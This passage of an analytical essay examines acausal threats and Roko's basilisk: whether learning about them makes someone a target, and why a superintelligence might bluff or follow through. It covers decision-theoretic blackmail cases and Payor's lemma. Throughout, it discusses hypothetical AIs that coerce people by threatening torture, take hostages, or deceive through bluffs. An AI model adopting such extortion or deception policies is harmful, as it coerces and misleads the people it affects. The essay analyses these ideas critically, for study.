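Even if all four premises are true, they concern the people whose conduct the threatener wants to change, and those aren't always the people who get hurt. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a villain who will kill fifty innocent hostages unless you kill the villain's enemy, who is also innocent. The threat can work only if you know about it, but the hostages don't need to know. They would be just as useful to the villain if they were asleep in a locked building.

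The same kind of threat can work without any contact. Suppose a future AI wants something from you and predicts that you care more about your sister than about yourself. It could adopt a policy of harming her if you don't comply. Your sister has never heard of acausal threats, but her ignorance doesn't protect her, because the AI is trying to influence you. Her safety depends on whether you have the threat in mind, so you might expose her to harm by learning about it.

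The threatener doesn't even have to threaten harm to a person. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an agent, again called Alice, who changes her goals so that she dreads the creation of a certain kind of sphere. She hopes Bob will then threaten to make a sphere and leave alone the things she originally cared about. This depends on a threatener being able to use anything the target badly wants to prevent. Someone who cares about all suffering gives a threatener an enormous choice of possible victims, nearly all of them unaware.

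The argument holds only in part if a threatener can use hostages. The threatener still has no reason to threaten someone who can't respond, so unaware people aren't targets. But their ignorance doesn't lower the chance that someone will harm them to influence another person.

Hostage-taking carries its own risk for the threatener when the victims matter to many people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that if a threat attacks something several powerful agents value, they may retaliate together. That could deter a threatener who has to live among them, but not one they can never reach.

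### Threateners who cannot tell who is aware

In the model, a threatener who can sort people always does at least as well as one who can't, because it saves c on every unaware person it leaves out. But finding out who is aware may cost something. With 18 or 19 aware people in a hundred, checking everybody is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.81 per person. If it costs more, a threatener facing 18 aware people gives up and one facing 19 threatens everyone. The unaware are therefore safest when the threatener can sort people at low cost, or when it can't sort them but too few people are aware to make a blanket threat worthwhile.

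A person who doesn't know what acausal blackmail is can't announce her ignorance the way someone else might announce a refusal to give in, because she would need to know about acausal blackmail to do so. She can only behave like someone who has never thought of it, and if the threatener spares people who behave that way, aware people can gain by imitating them. The threatener then has to punish some people who seem unaware or lose its leverage over aware people. A poorly received LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), suggests that someone who has thought deeply about the basilisk can't escape danger by pretending she hasn't. That may be true if the threatener can see through the pretence, but the post doesn't establish that any threatener could.

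A blanket threat can also be a single harm that falls on everyone at once. In a variation on the button case, Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. She could threaten all ten together and press it unless enough of them pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each person would then hope that the others pay, and that anyone who pays may still lose the $1,000 because too few others did. Unaware people make the threat less likely to work. If seven of the ten have never heard of it and Alice wants at least five payments, the remaining three have no reason to pay, because they can't meet the demand on their own. A largely unaware population would therefore protect its few aware members from this kind of threat.

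### Threats that punish ignorance

The fourth premise is that a threatener will leave out people it can't influence, but there is a reason to include them. If people know that the ignorant are exempt, they have a reason to stay ignorant. A threatener that wants more people to think about its demand might therefore punish ignorance as well.

Legal systems do something similar when they reject ignorance of the law as an excuse. A shop owner who breaks fire regulations she has never read is still fined, and the prospect of a fine gives other owners a reason to read them. This works because the owners know there are regulations they haven't read. Halpern and Rêgo's logic was built for people in this position, who are aware that they are unaware of something. For example, a chess player under time pressure understands all the rules but knows she hasn't seen every consequence of a move.

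Another invented example shows how punishing ignorance could benefit a threatener. Suppose that of a hundred people, 10 are fully aware of a threat, 40 know that such threats may exist but haven't looked into them, and 50 have no idea. With the same g, c and s as before, the threatener gains 45 by threatening only the fully aware. If it also punishes ignorance, suppose 20 of the 40 find out what the demand is and 10 of those comply. The threatener gains 100 from those 10 and loses 30 by punishing the other 30. If it can't tell the 40 from the 50 who have no idea, it also has to harm those 50, who could never have responded, in order to push the 40 to find out about the demand. That loses it another 50, but its total, including the 45 from the fully aware, is 65, which is still better than 45.

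*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* relies on a policy of this kind. It holds that an AI would punish people who ignored the basilisk for as long as it would have taken to convince them, had they considered it. But the policy can only motivate people who already suspect that it exists. To be one of the 40, you have to know that acausal threats are possible and work out that not looking into them is no excuse, and by then you are nearly aware of the threat. If hardly anyone is in the middle group, punishing ignorance uses the threatener's resources for little benefit.

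### A later threatener and a distant one

The third premise, that the threatener can tell who has the threat in mind, is far more plausible for some acausal threateners than for others. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) compares playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with playing against one in the next universe. You can't affect either copy's choice, but you will meet the copy in the next room afterwards. Armstrong reserves "fully" acausal for cases where the agents' futures never interact.

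Roko's AI is in a similar position to the copy in the next room. It can't send a message back to 2010, but it could search old forum posts, emails and browsing histories for people who had read about it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes three ways it might find people: searching such records, simulating more or less average human minds, and simulating whole classes of people or aliens. Only the records would identify particular individuals, and they would be incomplete because they would miss anyone who worked out the idea alone and never wrote about it.

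If the threatener has records, learning about the threat can make you a target. Reading a page leaves a trace that the AI can later use to tell that you were aware, and a policy of punishing aware people who didn't comply would then cover you. This is ordinary forward causation, so CDT and EDT both count it as a reason not to read. The reason applies only if the rest of the argument holds and such an AI would actually punish anyone.

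A distant threatener has no records of you. In *Acausal trade: being unusual* (2017), Armstrong stresses that agents with no causal connection to you "truly know nothing about you". They may have estimated statistically how often life evolves and what it tends to be like, perhaps using simulations to fill in the details. If you are an unusual creature, they can't find that out, and you can't tell them.

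Armstrong illustrates this with a person who happens to be put in charge of all humanity's choices and who reasons quite differently from other people. Because distant agents don't know about the appointment, that person can break off humanity's acausal trades without changing how those agents treat humanity. But a community can't plan to exploit this loophole, because if communities like ours made a practice of appointing such people, a distant agent with a good statistical picture of them would expect it.

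Awareness works in the same way. A distant threatener could estimate what share of a civilisation like ours comes to understand acausal threats and adjust its policy to that share, but it couldn't find out whether a particular person understood them, or harm that person directly. It could only harm things in its own part of the universe that the person cares about, such as copies it had made of her. It could easily make those copies aware of the threat, so in that sense it can distinguish aware agents from unaware ones. But it would be distinguishing kinds of agents, and the original person is only one member of a kind.

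### Whether your own learning changes anything

Suppose you are deciding whether to read an explanation of acausal threats, and the only possible threatener is distant. Under CDT, reading can't put you in more danger, because nothing you do affects the threatener's statistical picture, its policy or the number of copies it makes. If it threatens civilisations like yours, it does so whether or not you read the explanation.

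CDT gives a different answer if you might be a simulated copy. The user who asked about acausal extortion imagined an alien who watches simulated people and singles out those who realise it might exist. A simulated person's thoughts affect whoever is running the simulation, so for that person the alien is more like an AI with records than a stranger in another universe. Reading the explanation gives you thoughts that the alien's copies may share, and so perhaps a new reason to wonder whether you are one of them, but it doesn't turn an original into a copy.

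Under EDT, it matters whether reading would be bad news, and it may be. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, 90% of people like you come to understand acausal threats, so a distant threatener finds your kind worth threatening. In the second, only 5% do, and the threatener leaves your kind alone. Before you decide whether to read, the chance that your kind is under threat is 50%. If you read the explanation and understand it, that chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. If you don't read it and never understand it, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%. Your choice doesn't affect what the threatener does, but an EDT agent still has a strong reason not to read.

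Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, measures this sort of link by the probability that a distant civilisation takes the action analogous to yours if you take it, with its behaviour otherwise independent of yours. If that probability is 1% for each of a hundred distant people, and the same 1% applies when you decide not to read, then on average one more of them becomes aware if you read than if you don't. In the earlier model, one more aware person was enough to turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 4.5. The link is weaker if you are unusual, and there is no link to agents who never face a comparable choice.

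The more you know about what other people will choose, the less evidence your own choice gives you about theirs. Oesterheld has an example in which twenty people play a game like the prisoner's dilemma by post. You decide to cooperate because you expect people who think like you to do the same. Then a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your choice no longer gives you much evidence about theirs, so you lose that reason to cooperate.

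Most people wondering whether to read about Roko's basilisk are in a similar position, because they can easily find out that many others already have. *Slate* published an article on it in 2014, and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it that year. If a civilisation like ours is the kind in which many people come across such ideas, that is already clear, and one more reader adds almost no evidence. For someone who knows this, EDT comes close to agreeing with CDT that reading about a distant threatener makes no difference. An updateless agent might disagree, because it would choose the policy that looked best before it learned how many people had read about the idea. At that point, its own curiosity could still have been unwelcome evidence that others were curious too.

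## How much one must know to become a target

In the model with a hundred people, each person is either aware of a threat or unaware of it. Someone who has read one sentence about Roko's basilisk counts as aware, and so would someone who had obtained the AI's source code. If a threatener has a reason to harm only people who know as much as the second person, reading about the basilisk puts hardly anyone in danger.

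### Four grades of knowledge

Imagine a shopkeeper in a town with a protection racket. She might know up to four things about it:

1. the general idea, that gangs sometimes burn down the shops of people who don't pay
2. that a particular gang is probably working her street
3. what the gang demands, say $200 every Friday
4. whether the gang would really burn down her shop if she refused

A shopkeeper threatened by a protection racket can learn all of this quickly. The collector tells her about the gang and its price in one visit, and a burned-out shop down the road is good evidence that the gang isn't bluffing. The target of an acausal threat gets neither. She can pick up the general idea from a web page, but she has to work out the rest herself.

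People who write about acausal threats disagree about how much knowledge is dangerous. Roko required the least, since he thought it was enough to know about existential risks and give too little to reducing them. The user who asked *Is acausal extortion possible* feared that it was enough to understand how such threats work in general, without having a particular threatener in mind. Another LessWrong user, who argued in 2026 that the basilisk may work on humans, thought people also had to expect a superintelligence and follow a short argument for why it would punish them.

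Yudkowsky wrote in his angry reply of 2010, and again in his longer explanation of 2014, that the danger comes from modelling the AI in detail. The LessWrong user Raemon agrees in *worrying less about acausal extortion*, writing that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would mean simulating it in high resolution. Raemon would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying. A human vaguely imagining some future AI doesn't count as such a simulation.

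Thinking about the subject for a long time doesn't produce a detailed model. The shopkeeper could worry about gangs for months without learning whether a particular gang would burn down her shop. One commenter on Raemon's post had thought about acausal extortion for about ten months and was afraid of having gone into too much detail. But the commenter had thought about an AI, an alien or a human "in a kind of general way", which is still the general idea on the scale above.

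### Why a threatener would rather bluff

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a Reddit comment. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article on such thought experiments as implicit religion, dates the comment to 4 August 2014. He began with the usual objection that an AI which already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. This objection assumes causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky had proposed a rival theory himself, so he needed a reason that would hold even for an AI that reasoned acausally.

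Yudkowsky's reason was that the AI would do better by bluffing. It benefits if people act as if it will punish them, but carrying out the punishment only uses up resources. It has a reason to follow through only if people would disbelieve a bluff, which requires them to be able to tell a bluff from a real threat. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be able to do that, even if they tried.

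The earlier model can put numbers on this. With 19 aware people and the same gains and costs as before, a threatener that follows through expects to gain 95 and spend 9.5 on punishment. If it bluffs, it spends nothing, but it also gets nothing from people who can see that it is bluffing:

| | Nobody can spot a bluff | Everyone can spot a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener follows through** | 85.5 | 85.5 |
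| **Threatener bluffs** | 95 | 0 |

Now suppose that only some people can spot a bluff. Let d be the share of those who would comply with a genuine threat but would see through a bluff. Bluffing then earns 95(1 − d), which is less than 85.5 only if d is greater than 1/10. In the symbols used before, following through is worthwhile when

d > (1 − s)c / (sg)

If everyone complied, s would be 1 and the threatener would lose nothing by following through, because there would be nobody to punish. Armstrong's baron is in this position, since the countess always pays. Roko's AI isn't, because most people who have heard of it haven't given it all their money.

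The formula also shows a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. If the threatener loses only 0.001 by punishing someone, instead of 1, it should follow through as long as one in ten thousand of the would-be compliers can spot a bluff. His argument then requires humans to be almost completely unable to judge superintelligences, not just bad at it.

Some of Yudkowsky's allies accept this. A LessWrong commenter recalls an argument in which someone asked whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below something like 1 in 10²⁴, and Soares answered, "Flatly: yes." That answer would be hard to test. In its favour, the AI would know far more about people than they know about it, so it could work out what they were able to detect. Yudkowsky mentioned further obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case this argument had a flaw, so other people can't weigh them.

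### Checking a promise and checking a threat

The same problem comes up when agents try to cooperate. Suppose the other player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma tells you she will cooperate if and only if you do. If you can read her source code, she does best by making this true, and you both get $10. If you can't, and you believe her and cooperate, she can defect and get $15, leaving you with nothing. So you would be wiser to defect, and then you both end up with $1.

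A player who would cooperate has a reason to make this easy to see, but a player who wouldn't has an even better reason to fake it. So you need to know enough to tell an honest program from a good imitation, and Yudkowsky points out that this is hard even when both sides want cooperation to succeed.

In a blackmail case, the threatener "cooperates" by spending resources on punishment. A comment under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* gives the example of a blackmailer with five demands. The victim cooperates fully by meeting all five, and the blackmailer cooperates fully by punishing the victim in proportion to the number left unmet. The blackmailer wants to look as frightening as possible beforehand, but if the victim meets three demands, he would rather keep what he has gained from those and spend nothing on punishment for the other two.

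In the prisoner's dilemma, you gain $9 if you manage to check that the other player is honest, but checking that a blackmailer is serious only gives him a reason to be serious. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would put effort into checking a blackmailer, even if a human could succeed. A frightened person might try, hoping to find that the threat was a bluff, but if they became good enough at telling, they could give the blackmailer a reason to carry it out.

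One critic in the same comment thread thought the argument contradicted itself, and asked how anyone could know the threat is empty if the AI is clever enough to fool people into believing it will torture them. The reply was that a real superintelligence could fool people once it existed, but a person's crude mental picture of one has no such power. The critic answered that the AI has to convince people who live before it exists. That is true, but it weakens the threatener's position. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't send a misleading signal, so what people believe now will depend on their own imagination and arguments. The AI can take advantage of those beliefs later without doing anything to support them.

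The critic also objected that an AI that bluffs would do badly in Newcomb's problem, while Roko's argument assumes an AI that does well in it. In that problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. EDT and FDT recommend taking only the closed box when the predictor is reliable. But an AI can do this with a reliable predictor and still bluff humans, who are much worse at predicting it. The reply in the thread was that tricking the predictor is usually possible in real life, though Newcomb's problem rules it out.

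However, the predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to be slightly better than chance for an EDT agent to take only the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability p whatever you do, the agent values the closed box alone at p × $1,000,000, and both boxes at (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The closed box alone is better once p is above 0.5005. A large gain can therefore make a tiny amount of predictive ability matter, as can punishment that takes few resources. So Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on humans having practically no ability to predict superintelligences.

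### Whether a vague belief is enough

People often respond to threats that they can't check. Believers have fasted, confessed and given away property for fear of hell, though they could not confirm that it exists. Someone who reads about the basilisk could likewise give money to an AI company out of a vague fear that something terrible might happen otherwise. One commenter on *worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI shouldn't reason that torture slightly raises the chance that people will cooperate, and decide that this makes torture worthwhile.

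How much a person must know depends on whether the torture itself, or only the belief in it, makes them more likely to help build the AI. Suppose a man puts up a sign saying "Beware of the dog" and burglars stay away. If they would stay away whether or not he had a dog, the sign's success gives him no reason to buy one. He would have a reason if burglars listened for barking before breaking in. A vague belief in the basilisk works like the sign. It may well change what someone does, but if the person would believe the same thing about an AI that never punished anyone, an AI gains nothing by punishing people.

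Someone with a vague belief can therefore lose a lot of money without being in any danger from a threatener, since the money is gone even if no such AI ever exists. Another commenter, replying to the user who feared acausal extortion, wrote that anyone who gives in at our current level of knowledge is "merely a testament to the power of human imagination".

The dog sign also suggests a better version of the objection. Burglars may not listen at each house, but they may know from experience that nine in ten houses with a sign have a dog. One owner can't change that figure by getting rid of his dog, but if all the owners reason alike and get rid of theirs, burglars will eventually stop believing the signs. An FDT agent choosing for everyone who reasons as it does might therefore keep the dog. Vague beliefs about a threatener could support a real threat in the same way if they came from a record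 of what such threateners usually do, but nobody on Earth has such a record for superintelligences.

People might also know something about AIs by reasoning rather than experience. The LessWrong user who argued that the basilisk may work on humans says that most of a superintelligence's mind is irrelevant to whether it would punish people. On this view, only the short argument for punishing them matters, and a human can follow it. This argument has some merit, since you can predict what a calculator will display for 6288 + 1048 by doing the sum on paper, without knowing anything about its circuits.

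You can predict what a calculator will display by doing the sum yourself, because you already know that the calculator works and that it does nothing with the sum except display the answer. Similarly, a person would have to know that the short argument determines what the AI does. The user considers an AI that runs through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result, and replies that the person must have been wrong to think the argument sound. But people who make this mistake can't discover it. They will feel just as threatened by an AI that ignores the argument as by one that acts on it, so the AI can ignore the argument without weakening the threat.

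### When the demand is unknown

Even someone sure that a serious threatener existed would need to know what it wanted. A LessWrong user illustrates the problem with two possible future AIs that hate each other. AI A will torture anyone who didn't help to build it, and AI B will torture anyone who helped AI A. If the two are equally likely and equally cruel, helping AI A replaces one danger with another.

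Competing threats also reduce the threateners' incentives. Suppose that fear makes 30 people in a hundred help AI A and another 30 help its rival, AI B. If neither AI would otherwise have had any helpers, the threats don't change their relative chances. If people can't guess what AI A wants, knowing about the threat doesn't make them more likely to do it, so their susceptibility is zero.

One commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagines rival AIs competing for human support. "Roko's Judge" threatens people who don't help but also promises a wonderful future to those who do, so it would attract more support than the basilisk. "Roko's Discounter" offers the same terms for a single one-cent payment. "Roko's Benefactor" drops the threat and keeps the reward. The commenter expects the Benefactor to win, since most people would rather live in a world where nobody gets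 tortured. Another commenter replied that an AI can promise anything without keeping its word, and suggested a "Roko's Deceiver" might do best. If people can't tell which AI will keep its promises, they have no reason to pick the one with the best offer.

Ignorance of the details doesn't make every demand equally likely, however. A worried LessWrong user compared the situation to playing a chess engine, whose exact moves people can't predict, though they know it will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal will find it easier to pursue if it exists, so it is more likely to demand that people help create it than that they prevent it. If there were a 2% chance of an AI that punished people for not helping and a 1% chance of one that punished them for helping, helping would halve the risk of punishment.

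Another LessWrong commenter argued that there might be 10¹⁰⁰ possible beings to bargain with, so no single one could matter. This argument works only if the beings are all about equally likely, which the worried user denied.

A stronger reply is that "help me exist" means something different for each AI. Someone who helps one company build its AI first may prevent another company's AI from being built. The worried user suggested that two very similar AIs might not mind which of them came into existence, and that AIs indifferent to human welfare might act together against the rest. The user's opponent thought that such AIs would differ from one another as much as they differed from human-friendly ones. The opponent also pointed out that an AI has little reason to threaten a person who can only change the outcome slightly. The worried user answered that an AI might care about tiny changes in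 its chances, but its rivals would then care just as much about the matching drop in theirs.

Guessing what a threatener wants is harder still when it is in another universe. A commenter on *Is acausal extortion possible* objected that we don't even know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. The user who asked the question was inclined to believe that they do exist. The demand would still be unclear, because if every possible threatener exists somewhere, so do threateners with opposite demands. Someone who wanted to obey would need to know which demands were more common or came with worse punishments.

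### Proofs instead of simulations

Raemon's planet-sized brain is for simulating an AI, but agents may be able to learn about each other with less computation. *worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks they would do better to write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, because a proof can refer to itself without going on for ever.

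One tool for this is Payor's lemma. Write □x for "x is provable" and → for "if … then". The lemma holds that if you can prove □(□x → x) → x, you can also prove x. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then it is also true that "if x is provable, x is true", because an "if … then" statement with a true ending is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Anyone who has a proof of x can use line 1 to turn it into a proof of □x → x.
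3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 is now proved, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Suppose x means "both programs cooperate". Each program follows the rule that it cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens. Together, these rules make line 3 true. If both programs have this information and can search for proofs long enough, they find the six lines and cooperate without having to run each other.

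Replacing simulations with arguments may worry readers who felt safe because their brains couldn't simulate another agent. One anxious commenter on Raemon's post said that it "makes it a bit more scary", although Raemon had quoted Critch partly to reassure people. If a proof about another agent can be six lines long, perhaps an ordinary person could stumble on one that made a threat work.

Proofs save a great deal of computing, but they still require knowledge about the other agent, which goes into line 3. To use the lemma for a threat, let x mean "the AI would punish a refusal, and the target pays". Line 3 is true only if the AI really adopts the punishment when it finds the right proof, and the target really pays when she finds it. She may know how she would act, but to establish the part about the AI she needs reliable information about its program. If the AI is bluffing, line 3 is false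 and the proof fails. If she only guesses that line 3 is true, her conclusion is also a guess.

Under Critch's approach, a few reliable facts about how the threatener decides can therefore replace a full simulation. This matters a lot for two programs that can read each other's code, but much less for a person thinking about an AI that nobody has built, because she has no code to read. Raemon has heard arguments that superintelligences would rely on models that are neither simulations nor proofs, or on a mixture of techniques.

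Critch expects dealings between individual agents to matter less than norms that many agents can work out and support, and he thinks agents could refuse certain kinds of trade. This might protect people from extortion if enough agents agreed. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, questioned why distant civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their goals into one. He added that many of the agents might be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, with goals their makers never intended, which would make it even harder to predict what they would agree on.

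### Reasoners who know more than people do

If Yudkowsky is right about bluffing, people are safe because they know so little about superintelligences. He accepts that two AIs that know each other well enough might be able to cooperate confidently in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An AI that can check whether another agent will keep a promise can presumably also check whether it will carry out a threat. A threatener would then have a reason to intend to carry out its threat, at least if the AI might give in.

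The commenter on *worrying less about acausal extortion* who agreed with Yudkowsky about humans worries about the time after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares their goals. The commenter also doubts that people will soon solve the philosophical problems without help from a superintelligence. Raemon is more hopeful and expects that anyone able to simulate a blackmailing AI would probably also know how to trade with agents that don't extort. That may be true, but a threatener could still target someone who is able to find better partners.

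An AI acting on humanity's behalf could have the detailed model of a threatener that humans lack. The threatener might try to influence the AI by threatening to harm people, or copies of people, that the AI cares about. Those people would be hostages, so their own ignorance wouldn't protect them.

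## Knowing of a threat and being willing to give in

An AI that understood a threatener perfectly would still be a poor target if the threatener could predict that the AI would refuse to give in. This was Yudkowsky's second defence against the basilisk. It suggests a rival account of what exposes agents to threats, in which they attract threats by being predictably willing to give in, and knowing about a threat matters only for agents who would give in.

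### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and only the victim can, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program also sends the victim a letter explaining the situation. The blackmailer predicts perfectly what the victim would do on reading the letter, and she runs the program only if the victim would pay.

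A CDT agent who gets the letter has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so he pays. An EDT agent pays for the same reason. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program.

An FDT agent refuses to pay because she compares what would follow if her decision procedure, on reading such a letter, produced "pay" or "refuse". If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would run the program and she would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would foresee that and not run the program, so she would never receive the letter.

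Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Someone who always refuses gets the letter only when the blackmailer makes this mistake, and then loses $1,000,000, so her expected loss is 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Someone who always pays gets the letter every time and loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after getting the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

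They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip. At that rate refusing costs only $110 on average. The two policies cost the same at 0.1%, so they may have meant 0.11%:

| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment | Expected loss from always paying | Expected loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 |
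| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Even at 0.09%, the advantage of refusing is small and unevenly spread. If ten thousand people always refuse, they lose $9 million in total, and nine people bear the whole loss. If they always pay, they lose $10 million in total, or $1,000 each.

If e is the chance of error, d the demand and h the harm, refusing is the cheaper policy when e is less than d/h. If the blackmailer asked for $1 instead of $1,000, refusing would be cheaper only if the chance of error were below one in a million. An FDT agent gains little by paying small demands and refusing large ones if the blackmailer knows her limit. If she pays whenever the demand is below e × h, which is $900 in the example, the blackmailer will ask for $899, and she saves $1 compared with refusing everything.

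### What changes without a letter

The mechanical blackmailer predicts what her victim would do after reading the letter. A victim who had never heard of blackmail would learn all she needed from it, so her earlier ignorance wouldn't protect her. An acausal threatener has no letter to send, and its target must already have the idea. If the threatener predicts well, these are the people worth threatening:

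| | Would give in | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Already knows about the threat** | Worth threatening with or without a letter | Not worth threatening |
| **Doesn't know about the threat** | Worth threatening only with a letter | Not worth threatening |

Learning about an acausal threat therefore makes someone worth threatening only if she would give in to it. It can also change whether she would give in. People who read about the basilisk usually also read the arguments for ignoring it, and some of them probably become more determined to refuse.

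The letter also matters to the CDT agent because it tells him about a program he can stop by paying. If the threatener is in another universe, he can't affect it, so he ignores the threat. He might still respond to a threatener in his own future, because what he does now will affect what it later finds. An EDT agent might respond to either, since refusing could be bad news about what a distant threatener does.

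### Evidential blackmail

An EDT agent can also lose money to someone who doesn't threaten it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of an AI that trades shares. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million.

A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. She has the AI's source code and can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. Otherwise she sends nothing. She explains this rule in the message but doesn't reveal which of the two cases is true.

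When the message arrives, an AI that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news, so it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, as the losses for the two policies show:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI would pay** | Message arrives; loses $100m | No message; loses $150m | $100.2m |
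| **AI would refuse** | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150m | $0.6m |

The chance of a scandal is 0.4% in both rows. Being willing to pay affects only the circumstances in which the AI gets the message, and it costs the AI $99.6 million on average. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying can't affect the scandal. An FDT agent also refuses, because the scandal doesn't depend on the output of its decision procedure.

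In *Termite dilemma*, an article on a version of the case with an infested building, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail". The predictor who writes the letter adds that she didn't put the termites there. Likewise, the researcher never offers to cause or prevent the scandal, so she isn't making a threat in the sense used here. The case is still useful because the AI would be better off if it never heard from her.

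Suppose the AI could block her messages in advance. It would then face only the 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, which is $0.6 million on average. If it knows that it would pay on reading a message, it should be willing to spend up to $99.6 million on the block. It should want the block even though the message would be good news, since an AI that pays receives it only when there is no scandal. The reason is that reading the message would lead it to pay. An AI that refuses to pay has no reason to spend anything on the block, because it loses $0.6 million on average with or without it.

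### Two reasons for not wanting to know

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) compare two cases in which an EDT agent pays to learn less. One is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless she gives them $1. If she saw the contents, whatever they were, she would take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this and leave the closed box empty. So she pays the dollar, takes only the closed box without looking, and very probably finds $1 million in it. Like the AI that blocks the researcher's messages, she avoids information to stop herself from making a choice that she already knows would leave her worse off.

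In the other case, kidnappers have tossed a coin to decide whether to free a man called John or torture him. They show him a light, which is red with 90% probability if he is going to be tortured and 10% if he isn't. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that the next light is red regardless of how the coin landed. The kidnappers erase his memory between the two lights, so he never knows which one he is looking at. If he is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured, so EDT recommends paying. This calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason when you don't know which round you are in. On that view, John pays only to feel less sure that he will be tortured, since he can't change the result of the toss.

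Someone who avoids reading about acausal threats could be in either position. If she expects to give in, she resembles the AI that blocks its messages, and ignorance may save her from doing something harmful. If she would refuse, but avoids reading because reading would be bad news about how many people like her have the idea, she is more like John.

### When the target may be a simulation

A CDT agent can't affect a distant threatener, but the agent might itself be a simulation run by the threatener. The alien in *Is acausal extortion possible* plans to have a superintelligence create vast numbers of simulations of you and torture them unless you do what the alien wants. The simulations have exactly the same experiences as you, so you can't tell whether you are one of them. If you are, refusing will get you tortured, which is an ordinary causal effect.

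Suppose complying costs $1,000 and the torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent that cares only about what happens to itself will comply if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is a simulation and will be tortured for refusing. The usual objection is that people lack the computing power to model a superintelligence. The user who proposed this thought it avoided that objection because a person would only have to model the alien, which isn't superintelligent.

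However, that 0.1% has to be the probability that four things are all true: the alien exists, is running simulations of this particular agent, wants what the agent has guessed, and really punishes refusals. Yudkowsky's argument about bluffing casts doubt on the last of these. The alien wants something from the original person, who can't see whether it is running any simulations. If the possibility alone makes her comply, the alien can get what it wants without creating or torturing anyone.

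Simulations can also make an agent harder to exploit. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* suggests that a CDT agent may take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because she might be in the predictor's simulation, where her choice determines what goes in the real box. Treutlein (2017) explains in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that she can't rule this out because the prediction only works if the simulated agent doesn't know she is in a simulation. An agent with this uncertainty has to reason from a more impartial position, which makes her reasoning more updateless.

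A CDT agent could resist mechanical blackmail if she thinks she might be a simulation. Suppose the blackmailer predicts her response perfectly by simulating her reading the letter, and the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. If she expects to refuse, she can infer that the blackmailer would never send the real agent a letter. She must therefore be the simulation, and refusing protects the real agent. If she expects to pay, the real agent will get a letter too. She may then think there is an even chance that she is the real agent, in which case refusing would cost $1,000,000, so she pays. Both expectations are self-confirming, and CDT doesn't tell her which to start with.

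### Whether refusing is rational

Critics of FDT think refusing can be irrational even if refusers do well on average. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay $1 once. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if refusers rarely face blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

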